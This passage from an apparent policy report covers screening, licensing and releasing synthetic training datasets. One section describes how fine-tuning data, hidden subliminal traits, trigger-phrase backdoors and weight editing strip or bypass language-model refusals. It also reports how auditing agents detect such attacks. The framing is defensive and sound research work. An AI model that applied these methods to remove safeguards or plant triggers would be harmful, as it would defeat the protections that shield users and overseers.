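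*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of a model's weights were trained instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves, named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested with none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Hosting platforms still have reason to worry about the effect because LoRA is cheap and very common, but a trainer who can afford full fine-tuning has a simple way to avoid it.

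The shared-base condition further limits the danger, since data from a closed model is unlikely to pass hidden traits to an open-weight student from another developer. The risk is greater when one person uses a popular open-weight model to write a dataset and thousands of others use the same model as their starting point.

### A screening procedure

Testing a dataset for these effects is much cheaper than testing it for dangerous capabilities, because the tester needs only a small open-weight model and public collections of harmful prompts. No specialists are needed to judge the answers. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest check.

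The reviewer first classifies the content. A capable language model with a written policy is much better at this than a standard moderation filter. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 explicitly harmful examples through three moderation tools, the tools flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. The model should read every row, since a random sample of 100 rows will miss the harmful ones 37% of the time if they make up 1% of the data. Even a perfect classifier would pass Alpaca, whose rows are each harmless, and the number sequences in subliminal learning. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher model's numbers from an ordinary teacher's, and it did barely better than guessing.

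Next the reviewer fine-tunes one copy of a small test model on the dataset and another on the same amount of ordinary instruction data. The second copy is the baseline, as the substitute is when measuring marginal gain. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, so a rise of 20 points would be typical of ordinary instruction data. The test model must refuse harmful requests reliably before fine-tuning. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) excluded one Mistral model because it initially refused only 16% to 18% of them. The reviewer needs at least three runs with different seeds because results can vary widely between runs.

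Screening with a small test model will usually miss emergent misalignment from insecure code, which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistently only above 200 billion parameters. It will also miss subliminal traits unless the test model shares a base model with the teacher, the model that generated the data. A reviewer who knows which open-weight model generated the data should therefore test the data on that model.

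The reviewer then measures how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones, before and after training. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and training data with many refusals can push a model in that direction.

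Answers are hard to score reliably. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* warns that searching for stock refusal phrases undercounts refusals by an amount that varies with the model's style. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a test for explicit refusals and a safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, mostly because the model had answered safely without a recognisable refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to safety questions with single letters, and that an automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. Refusal, harm and coherence therefore need separate scores.

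Standard prompts also miss behaviour that appears only under a condition. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, with the harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on requests without the phrase and 63.3% on requests with it.

Finally, the reviewer checks for unexpected traits. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark is a good starting point because it scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. A single score would hide this. The reviewer should run the tests with and without the system prompt from the training data, because of Nief and colleagues' result.

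A reviewer can also examine the data directly for hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that approximately recovers the instruction that gave a teacher its trait, even from datasets that had little effect on the student, so it is useful to reviewers who can't test every student model. But reviewers can't test for every possible preference, and they will probably miss a trait they didn't think to look for.

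Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined these checks by giving an AI agent the training data, the model before and after fine-tuning, and tools for running tests, including tests adapted to what it found in the data. They tried it on eight published attacks, chosen because each example looked harmless by itself, and on five harmless datasets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of audits of harmless models, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks, compared with 23.1% for reading the data alone and 19.4% for running a standard benchmark alone.

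That is a large improvement, but the agent would still be hard to use on a hosting platform. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 datasets, of which 100 are attacks. The agent would flag about 56 of the attacks and about 1,000 harmless datasets, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. The 1% false-positive rate is also rough, since it rests on 100 audits of five harmless models. An alarm can justify human review but not automatic removal.

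### Whether withholding such data achieves anything

The main objection to restricting safeguard-removing datasets is that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals without one. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the internal activations, and software can edit the weights to suppress it without fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found that models edited this way answered 68.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 12.5% for the original models. Fine-tuning on uncensored data produced a similar rise, 57 points compared with 55, and the samples were too small to rank the two methods.

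Weight editing has also become easier. Lin and colleagues' mid-2025 count includes 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning and 548 made by editing weights. Later that year, a free tool reduced the editing to one command. By early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new original models without refusals, according to 10a Labs, and total production had risen from about 89 a month to about 338. One person used it on models from 72 base families in 79 days.

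This greatly weakens the case for restricting data on grounds of convenience or scale. Datasets do spread. Lin and colleagues found that each dataset named in the models' descriptions had contributed to about five models on average. But someone who can't get a particular dataset can run one command instead, or write ten examples. Withholding data whose only effect is to remove refusals from open-weight models would therefore achieve very little.

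The objection that weight editing makes such datasets redundant fails in two situations. The first is when the model is closed. Weight editing requires access to the weights, but a customer can upload a dataset to a provider's fine-tuning service, as Qi and colleagues did. Providers can screen those uploads and close the service, and the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues used is no longer available. While such services exist, a dataset built to pass screening unnoticed is still worth withholding. The second situation is when a dataset's harmful answers contain real expertise. Weight editing unlocks only what the model already knows, but training on expert answers can teach it something new. In that case the reviewer should measure capability as well as refusals.

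Restriction also hinders defenders, who use the same data to train filters and test refusals. Thakur and Hausenloy also propose using synthetic data for adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. Public collections have large gaps. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, report that one open dataset had fewer than ten examples on child safety, too few to train a model on. Their IBM software generates adversarial prompts and safe replies to fit an organisation's written policy.

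IBM's approach suggests that much defensive work does not need harmful answers. Training a filter to screen requests takes only the requests and their labels, and refusal training takes requests and refusals. Training filters that screen a model's output and testing defences against malicious fine-tuning do require harmful answers, but fewer people do this work. An author can therefore publish the requests, labels and safe replies openly and release the harmful answers only through gated access.

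None of this applies to ordinary data that erodes refusals by accident, because the people who train on it usually want to keep the refusals. A warning in Alpaca's description would protect people, whereas withholding the dataset would not. An author who has run the before-and-after test can publish the results, along with the test model, number of runs and training method, and suggest adding safety examples. Trainers would then know to test their own models, which would still be necessary because the effect varies so much from one model to another.

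## Finding out which licences and terms apply

A dataset can pass the tests for capability and safeguards even if its author has no right to publish it, or a trainer has no right to use it in a commercial product. The permissions come from agreements that different people made at different times. A provider's terms of service bind the holder of the account that generated the text, while licences on seed data and open-weight models set conditions for anyone who copies or adapts the material. Clearing a dataset means finding all of these terms and licences and working out which uses they allow.

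### How to clear a dataset

Suppose an author collects 20,000 programming questions from a forum whose users publish under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. This licence lets people adapt a text if they credit the original and publish the result under the same licence. The author uses Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to rephrase the questions, a GPT model through OpenAI's API to write the answers, and Claude through a personal Pro subscription to correct the answers that fail a test.

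The author starts by listing every model that wrote text still in the file. People usually remember the teacher model and forget the models that rephrased, translated, corrected or transcribed. Here three models wrote parts of the data, so a description that named only GPT would miss two sets of terms. A model that only scored the examples adds no text, but its scores are outputs too, so its provider's terms also belong on the list.

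For each model, the author then needs the terms that applied on the day it generated the text. OpenAI's terms dated 14 March 2023, the day after the Stanford team announced Alpaca, gave customers ownership of the output "subject to your compliance with these Terms" (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, assign the output without that condition. A customer who broke the 2023 terms might therefore never have owned the text, while one who breaks the current terms still owns it but has broken a contract. Anyone clearing the Alpaca data would need a version from before 14 March.

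The type of account matters as much as the date. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of its coding tool through those plans. The corrections in the example therefore fall under the consumer terms, but use of the same model through an API key would fall under the commercial terms. Scripted collection can break a consumer agreement whatever the data is for. OpenAI, for example, forbids personal users to extract output automatically. It also requires business customers to hold their own users to the same restrictions as themselves, so people who use another company's app built on its API are covered too.

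Some products carry extra conditions that override the general agreement. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, generated code may be subject to third-party licences, including open-source ones, and speech from ChatGPT's voice feature is for non-commercial use only. Under OpenAI's agreement, any order form a business has negotiated takes precedence over everything else.

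The author checks the licences of the seed data last, then combines all the conditions and applies the strictest to the whole file. In the example, OpenAI's terms prohibit competing models, Anthropic's consumer terms may prohibit more than that, Llama's licence sets naming rules for a published student model, and the forum's licence requires credit and release of the result under the same licence. But the forum's ShareAlike licence also forbids adding restrictions, so the author can't publish the adapted questions under a licence that bans competing models, and no single licence meets all the conditions.

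The author could separate the questions from the answers and publish each under its own conditions. It would usually be simpler to regenerate the answers and corrections with an open-weight model whose licence does not restrict its outputs. This takes little compute for a dataset of Alpaca's size, but much more for one built from long agent transcripts.

### What providers forbid

OpenAI tells personal users not to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The May 2025 version of its agreement for business and API customers bars them from using outputs to develop models that compete with its "products and services", with two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to build models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute those models, and they may fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. A company can therefore train a private spam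 filter on GPT's labels. If it uploads the filter to Hugging Face, the exception no longer applies, but OpenAI would still have to show that the filter competes with its products and services.

OpenAI (2023) already included these exceptions in the business terms it published that November. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that a revised business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so an author with data from 2025 and 2026 would have to check both versions.

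Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms word their restrictions on model training differently. The consumer terms bar users from developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". This phrase could cover only models that compete with Claude, or it could count all model training as competition. The commercial terms refer to "competing AI models" and allow exceptions that Anthropic expressly approves. According to the text that ConductAtlas recorded, they also prohibit customers from supporting a third party's attempt to do what the clause forbids.

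That last prohibition matters to dataset authors because someone who publishes a file of Claude's answers without training a model has not built a competing product, but may have supported others in building one. Whether they have probably depends on whether they knew or intended that the file would be used that way. OpenAI's clause is less restrictive for publishers because it forbids using outputs to develop models but has no equivalent wording about helping others.

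Anthropic's usage policy applies to every customer and may be stricter than either agreement. A new version took effect on 12 November 2026. ConductAtlas summarises the policy as prohibiting the use of outputs to train other AI models without prior authorisation, whether or not they compete. The summary may not capture the clause exactly, so an author planning to train a small non-competing model on Claude's outputs should read the policy itself before relying on the word "competing" in the commercial terms.

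Google tells users of its Gemini API not to "develop models that compete with the Services". Its general terms, as revised in May 2024, went further, listing the use of AI-generated content from its services to develop machine-learning models as a form of abuse. Smaller providers have similar rules. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, restricts training on its outputs without written permission, as Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026) report in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*. By contrast, DeepSeek's terms in January 2025 listed distillation as a permitted use of its outputs.

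| Terms | What customers may not do with outputs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal accounts (January 2026) | Develop models that compete with OpenAI | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, business and API accounts (May 2025) | Develop models that compete with its products and services | Private classifiers; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, personal accounts | Develop competing products, "including" AI models | None in the clause |
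| Anthropic, commercial accounts | Build competing products or models, or support others who try | Express approval |
| Google, Gemini API | Develop models that compete with the service | None in the clause |
| Sarvam AI | Train AI models | Written permission |
| DeepSeek (January 2025) | No ban on distillation | Not needed |

Clauses other than the output restriction are also relevant. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and sorted the prohibitions into 15 categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's covered 13 and xAI's covered seven. The differences matter most for safety data, because a dataset author who, to train a filter, asks a commercial model for answers about weapons may break the usage policy whether or not the filter competes with the provider.

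Davidson and colleagues also found that the terms were often vague or contradictory and changed irregularly, so researchers had to guess what a company meant. They had particular trouble with Google, whose rules for Gemini were spread over several documents. A dataset author who can't tell whether a use is permitted can ask the provider, and should keep the reply with the dataset.

### Open-weight licences that reach the student

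A permissive licence on a model's weights usually doesn't restrict the model's outputs. Some open-weight licences, however, set conditions on any other model trained on the model's outputs, and these conditions have changed between releases.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, but anyone who publishes a model trained on Llama's outputs must start its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron follows the naming rule, but DeepSeek's distilled model built on Llama 3.3 does not, because its name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, doesn't start with "Llama".

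Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, defined a "model derivative" to include any model trained on synthetic data from Gemma to perform like it. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on Google's list of prohibited uses. The definition closely follows the one in the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which researchers drew up for open models such as BLOOM in 2022. These licences permit commercial use and modification but forbid a list of harmful uses, and anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must impose the same list.

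Gemma's terms expressly exclude outputs from the definition of a derivative, so the obligation applies to the student model and not to the dataset. An author can therefore publish a file of Gemma 3's answers under a permissive licence without doing anything wrong, but a trainer who sees only that licence may unknowingly create a derivative of Gemma. This is reason enough for a dataset's description to name the teacher model, even when the author has no duty to mention that model's terms.

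DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, which does not restrict the use of outputs, and stated that users could distil the model to train other models. By switching from Gemini's traces to DeepSeek-R1's, the s1 team also stopped relying on a provider that restricts how its outputs are used.

| Licence | Models it still governs | Condition on a student trained on the outputs |
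|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences | Llama 2, Llama 3 | Not allowed, unless the student is itself a version of the same Llama model |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 licences | Llama 3.1 to 4 | Name must begin with "Llama" if published |
| Gemma terms | Gemma 1 to 3 | Prohibited uses pass to a student made to perform like Gemma |
| RAIL licences | BLOOM and others | Prohibited uses pass to a student made to perform like the teacher |
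| Apache 2.0 | Gemma 4 | None |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | None |

Each licence covers the models released under it, and a later licence doesn't replace an earlier one. Meta's 2024 change therefore didn't alter the terms for datasets already generated with Llama 3, and Google's choice of the Apache licence for Gemma 4 doesn't lift the earlier terms from a student model trained on Gemma 3 outputs. Whether a use is allowed can depend on the teacher model's version number, which authors often leave out.

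### Agaram 2.5B

Few developers publish a full account of the terms attached to their training data. Kumaresan and colleagues did so for Agaram 2.5B, a language model mainly for Tamil that three people trained from scratch and released in October 2026. They used about 50 billion tokens of text, and the whole project, including an earlier model, cost about $13,900.

The team allowed commercial models such as Claude and GPT to write code, help plan the work and write the user's side of training conversations, but allowed only open-weight models to write the assistant's replies. Most of the replies came from the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, whose Apache licence puts no condition on models trained on its output. If the team had used Gemma 3, Google could have argued that Agaram was a derivative of it.

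The team checked the data for an earlier version of the model against its own rule and found one violation. In a set of 122 fixed conversations about the model's identity, Claude had rewritten 37 lines, including some of the assistant's answers. The released model's data does not include this set. Even a careful team with a written policy broke it in a small part of the data, which suggests that a developer who relies on memory will miss more.

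The more serious problems came from material that other people had made. The team had stopped reviewing datasets one by one and instead used any dataset whose Hugging Face page showed an open licence, however the publisher had obtained the text. This rule excluded non-commercial licences but counted the GNU General Public Licence, or GPL-3.0, as open. A Tamil translation of the Alpaca data passed because it was labelled GPL-3.0. The original Alpaca data is under a non-commercial licence, so the rule would have rejected the translation if its label had matched its source.

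The team faced a different difficulty with the two text-recognition tools it used to turn scanned Tamil books into text. The licence of one, *indic-ocr*, treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. The other, Sarvam AI's service, bans training without written permission. Kumaresan and colleagues put the text from the two tools at 0.27% of the tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 0.89% in the final stage. That makes about 175 million tokens, or 0.35% of the total. The team asked both organisations for permission, and neither had granted it by 26 October.

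The team still released the weights under Apache 2.0. It argues that a model trained on a dataset isn't a copy or adaptation of it, so Alpaca's non-commercial licence would not apply to the model. Kumaresan and colleagues call this a position and not settled law, and concede that it doesn't address the text-recognition terms, which are conditions on using a tool. The Apache licence covers only the team's own rights, and a NOTICE file distributed with the model names the material whose terms differ.

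This is unusually candid, and the NOTICE file is a good choice because the Apache licence requires anyone who redistributes the work to keep its notices. But the model's Hugging Face page still shows an open licence, so a developer who applied the team's own admission rule to Agaram would see that label and stop checking.

The case also shows that clearance is easier before training than after. The team could have left out the text from both tools and lost only about a third of one percent of its tokens, although Tamil books are scarce and their text may be worth more than its share suggests. Removing it now would mean repeating a pretraining run that cost about $4,765. Retraining would cost a larger-scale developer far more, and that developer would be even less likely to do it.

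### Missing and wrong labels

Agaram's problem with Alpaca is common. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in an audit first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. The group's second audit, in late 2024, also covered speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions.

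Later audits found that the problem persisted. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), from LG AI Research, used an AI agent to trace datasets back through their sources. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) remained commercially usable once the agent counted the terms of everything they contained. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) followed licences from models on Hugging Face into software on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where an application used a licensed model, the developer dropped restrictions by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

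Those percentages depend on legal assumptions. The LG figure is based on the assumption that a restriction on a source also applies to everything built from it. This is the cautious reading, and the Agaram team disputes it for models. The assumption is much safer for datasets, since a dataset that contains another dataset's text copies that text.

A file can easily get the wrong licence label because the person who uploads it chooses the licence from a list and nobody checks the choice. People can only license what they control. The translator who labelled the Tamil version of the Alpaca data GPL-3.0 could license the new Tamil wording, but could not lift the Stanford team's non-commercial condition on the original text. Under the Creative Commons licence, each later recipient gets permission for that text directly from the Stanford team, on the original conditions.

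Most such labels are probably honest mistakes. Uploaders apply the licence they use for their code, pick one they have heard of, or assume that a file anyone can download is free to use. These mistakes mislead the next user as much as a lie would. Each person who reuses the data can point to the label on the copy they used, and after two or three copies the original condition is no longer visible.

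A correct copyright licence label can also omit contract terms that may apply to a dataset. Kumaresan and colleagues list another training set, Tamil Orca, that was made with help from commercial models. Its page gives an Apache 2.0 label, which doesn't cover who provides those models or what the providers forbid. The uploader may never have agreed to the providers' terms, and the courts would have to decide whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the file. A trainer who wants to follow the terms anyway can't find them from the label.

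A user of someone else's dataset should therefore trace its sources back to the originals, read the terms at each stage, and treat a missing licence as a lack of permission. This is laborious for large mixtures, but an AI agent like the one the LG researchers used can do a first pass. The user can then concentrate on the sources that make up most of the data and on any with a non-commercial or share-alike condition.

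### Whether output restrictions are fair

Providers defend output restrictions mainly as a way to protect their investment. Training a leading model is very expensive, while the Stanford team needed less than $600 to collect the Alpaca data and train on it. If any customer could use a model's answers to build a rival product, providers would have less reason to sell access to their best models, or would charge more and hide more of the useful text. On this view the restriction is mild, since few customers want to train a model. This defence is weakened because providers have also hidden their models' reasoning, so customers now face both the restriction and the hidden text.

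A second defence of the clauses is safety. A student model can acquire some of a teacher's abilities without its filters or refusals, and Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that even harmless-looking outputs can carry hazardous skill. The concern is serious, but the clauses address it badly because they depend on whether a student competes, not on whether it is dangerous. A university that used a commercial model's refusals to make a rival open model safer could be in breach, while a company that trained a specialised model with no safeguards might not be, unless it broke some other rule. The Gemma and RAIL approach fits the safety argument better because it allows the training and forbids harmful uses.

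Critics object that the restrictions stop customers from using text the supplier has agreed they own to compete with that supplier. Similar clauses are common in software contracts, and customers who dislike them can now choose from several good open-weight teachers with permissive licences. That reply is stronger than it was in 2023 but incomplete, because in the *CoT-Proxy* experiments the closed teacher still produced a better student than the open-weight one. Customers who obey the restriction may therefore end up with a weaker model.

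The word "compete" makes the objection more pressing, because providers keep entering new markets. OpenAI's current service terms cover healthcare, financial services, website building and business listings as well as chat. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI launched a health product in January 2026. A medical software company that trained a model on GPT's outputs in 2025 might have had no reason to see OpenAI as a competitor. Since the business agreement refers to OpenAI's products and services in general, such a company takes on a risk it can't assess when it signs.

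Academic researchers have a different complaint. Their work seldom threatens a provider's sales, but they have to decide whether an open model counts as competition, and Davidson and colleagues found little guidance in the terms. Providers are usually said to tolerate academic datasets, and people have reused the Alpaca data for years, but this tolerance mostly benefits those who take the risk. The Agaram team barred commercial models from writing its assistant replies, while less scrupulous developers could use stronger teacher models.

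The most familiar objection to providers' terms is that AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books. Providers can answer that their customers accepted a contract, while people who wrote public web pages had no contract with them, and that training on lawfully obtained text may be legal without permission. The distinction is real, but it reflects poorly on providers, because it gives the people whose writing they used without asking less protection than the providers themselves have.

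The terms for personal accounts are also unbalanced. OpenAI may use what personal users write, and the answers they receive, to develop its services unless they opt out, but those users may not train a competing model on the same answers. The terms for business customers are fairer, since OpenAI does not train on their content unless they agree. These terms do not prove that a provider should have to let rivals copy its work, but they weaken any claim that copying text to train a model is wrong in itself, which leaves providers to rely on the commercial argument.

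The commercial argument justifies a narrower clause than most providers use. It supports a ban on collecting answers in bulk to build a general-purpose rival, but hardly supports a clause that leaves a linguist or a spam-filter company unsure whether it covers them. Providers could exempt non-commercial research, define competition by the products they sold when the customer generated the text, and let customers train models for their own internal use. OpenAI's exception for private classifiers is a small step in this direction. A limit on volume would be harder to get right, since 1,000 reasoning traces were enough to make a large difference to the s1 model.

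## Choosing how to release a dataset

After clearing the licences, an author still has to decide how much of the dataset to release, and to whom. The options range from posting the whole dataset on a public site to publishing only a description of it. Most synthetic datasets can safely be made public in full. The hard part is identifying the exceptions before release, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

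### What the decision depends on

Marginal gain comes first. If anyone can have an open-weight model write similar examples overnight, a restriction burdens honest users for nothing.

Weight editing already removes refusals from open-weight models, so a dataset's effect on safeguards matters mainly when the dataset is built to pass the screening on a provider's fine-tuning service or when its harmful answers contain real expertise.

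The case for releasing a dataset openly because of its defensive value is stronger when many developers need it. If thousands of small developers need the data to build filters, a slow approval process will shut many of them out. Sending the data directly to users preserves most of its defensive value when only a dozen laboratories can use it.

Personal data needs separate treatment because the harm from publishing it does not depend on marginal gain. Publishing someone's medical history harms that person even if a student model learns nothing from it.

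Finally, an author can open a restricted dataset later but can't recall copies of an open one. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would ban models of real people. The announcement prompted users to organise an archive, download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* recounts. When the possible harm is severe and the evidence is thin, it is better to start with restrictions and set a date for reviewing them. Ordinary instruction data can be open from the start, since restricting it would only delay other people's work.

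### The options from open to closed

Publishing a dataset in full does not prevent misuse, but it lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, anyone can check the two conflicting counts of safe pairs in BeaverTails because the file is public. Full publication fails when the author has overlooked a hazard. Authors also choose it by habit. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed 13 collections of prompts that request malicious code and found that all 13 were fully open at first release. Five had no explicit licence on their paper's page or dataset page.

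Publication after filtering means removing the dangerous rows and releasing the rest. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of something dangerous, but avoided the dangerous knowledge itself. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

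The team behind the WMDP benchmark removed 122 biology questions, about 7% of those written, from the public release and kept them as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after the team applied a method for erasing hazardous knowledge, so the filtered set remained useful for its purpose. The whole benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, which few dataset authors could afford. Filtering is also less reliable for training data than for a test, since harmless-looking examples can still teach a model a hazardous skill.

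In a staged release, the author publishes a sample or the least sensitive part, watches what happens, and then publishes more. OpenAI did this with its GPT-2 model in 2019, releasing four sizes over nine months. Staging limits a mistake to the part already published, but it delays the full release. Authors rarely see what people do with a dataset, so the waiting period may teach them little. The first stage can also be enough for an attacker, since fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

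Gated release makes users identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, its gates automatically admit anyone who shares a username and email address by default. An author can instead approve each request by hand, add questions to the form and withdraw a user's access at any time. Many gates stay close to the default. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that users often get into gated models just by agreeing to share their username and email address. *SynthForensics* (2026), a collection of AI-generated deepfake videos, admits everyone who accepts its terms.

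An automatic gate deters casual copying and gives the author a list of recipients to contact if, for example, someone later finds a phone number in the data that should be deleted. It won't stop a person with a throwaway email address. Manual approval is stronger, but the author has to review requests for years, and requests may go unanswered once the author changes jobs. Withdrawing access under either system blocks new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies.

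Sharing a dataset only with vetted researchers means judging each applicant instead of relying on a form. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests which biology questions models refuse, using 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built it, gives the data on request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The organisation shares the questions selectively and has kept them off the public web, which also keeps them out of training data.

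Vetting takes up applicants' time and favours those with well-known employers. Marshall and colleagues list ways it can fail: approved users share their credentials, impostors pose as researchers, institutions differ in how well they supervise, and checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intent.

A stricter form of sharing keeps the data on the owner's computers. In a trusted research environment, approved users send in their code and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through the OpenSAFELY system. Only this kind of sharing lets an owner really end access, because users never hold a copy. Model training is harder to control, because anyone who exports the weights takes out much of what the model learned from the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data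 of Concern*, therefore propose barring the export of weights trained on the most hazardous material. They acknowledge that such environments are expensive, particularly when they include enough computing power for AI training.

The most closed option is to publish only a description of the dataset. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical detail, combines this with restricted sharing. The public release contains the risk categories, summaries of 24 scenarios, prompt templates with placeholders for the sensitive details, scoring rules, analysis code and overall results. Outsiders can inspect the method but can't fully repeat the experiment, so they have to take more of the paper's claims on trust. Publishing only a description also fails as a safeguard if readers can use it to recreate the dataset, as they could have done with Alpaca's prompt and the name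 of its teacher model on their own.

### Existing norms and how far they bind

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with their papers. One question covers safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors can answer "N/A" if they think the paper poses no such risks. The guidelines recommend usage rules or safety filters for risky models, but their only advice specific to datasets is about unsafe images in scraped collections. The guidelines encourage "a best faith effort" and set no minimum.

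*It's All Training* (2026) answered "N/A" for SYNTH, a synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, which its developers generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They cited the small size of the models they trained on it, the openly licensed sources, and high safety scores from an outside annotation model. The answer is probably right, because the material is encyclopaedic and the developers designed a fifth of the main set of questions to elicit refusals, corrections or hedged replies, which may help a student model keep its tendency to decline.

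The reasons given don't fully support the conclusion. The small size of the developers' models limits the risk from those models, but anyone can train a larger one on the 80 billion tokens. Safety scores for the text also can't replace testing a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning on it.

Other authors read the question just as narrowly. *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (2026), a benchmark about groups of genes that produce useful compounds, answered "N/A" because it is neither a high-risk generative model nor a scraped personal dataset. The benchmark may well be harmless, but the same reason would apply to a file of expert weapons advice. Authors respond more fully when their dataset resembles the examples in the question. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a set of brain scans, gates access to the data, forbids attempts to identify volunteers and requires anyone who redistributes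 the data to keep the same conditions.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology, mentions gated release among the measures authors might consider. NeurIPS (2026) tightened its documentation rules in May. Authors who submit datasets to its Evaluations and Datasets Track must include machine-readable information on their creation, limitations and intended use, but can choose how to release them.

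Hosting platforms have more power because they can remove a file. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that their content could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and Hugging Face may disable content or close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* records that the policy also restricts content that attempts to generate malicious code. Read literally, that restriction could cover the prompt collections that researchers use to test refusals. None of the clauses quoted there covers data that weakens a model's refusals.

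Biology has the most developed proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues sort data about viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it, with stricter controls at each higher level.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
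| 2 | Data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced dangerous traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening, in a trusted research environment |

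The evidence for restricting such data comes from models trained without it. Leaving viral proteins out of the protein model ESM3's training data noticeably lowered its scores on virus tasks, and the genome model Evo 2 predicted human viruses poorly after its developers excluded related genomes. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans then improved its predictions. Controlling data could therefore make it safer to publish model weights, provided that nobody can easily get the missing data elsewhere, so the proposal covers only newly created data. It remains a proposal, and its creators call the data types preliminary.

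None of these norms sets release conditions for synthetic training datasets as a class. The biological proposal comes closest, because level 1 includes protein structures that prediction models generate from sequences. It puts them at the same level as structures measured in a laboratory, which is sensible because the risk depends on what a student model can learn from the data, regardless of its source. A general norm for synthetic datasets could work the same way. NeurIPS could add synthetic datasets to the examples in its question and ask authors for the marginal gain and the result of a refusal test.

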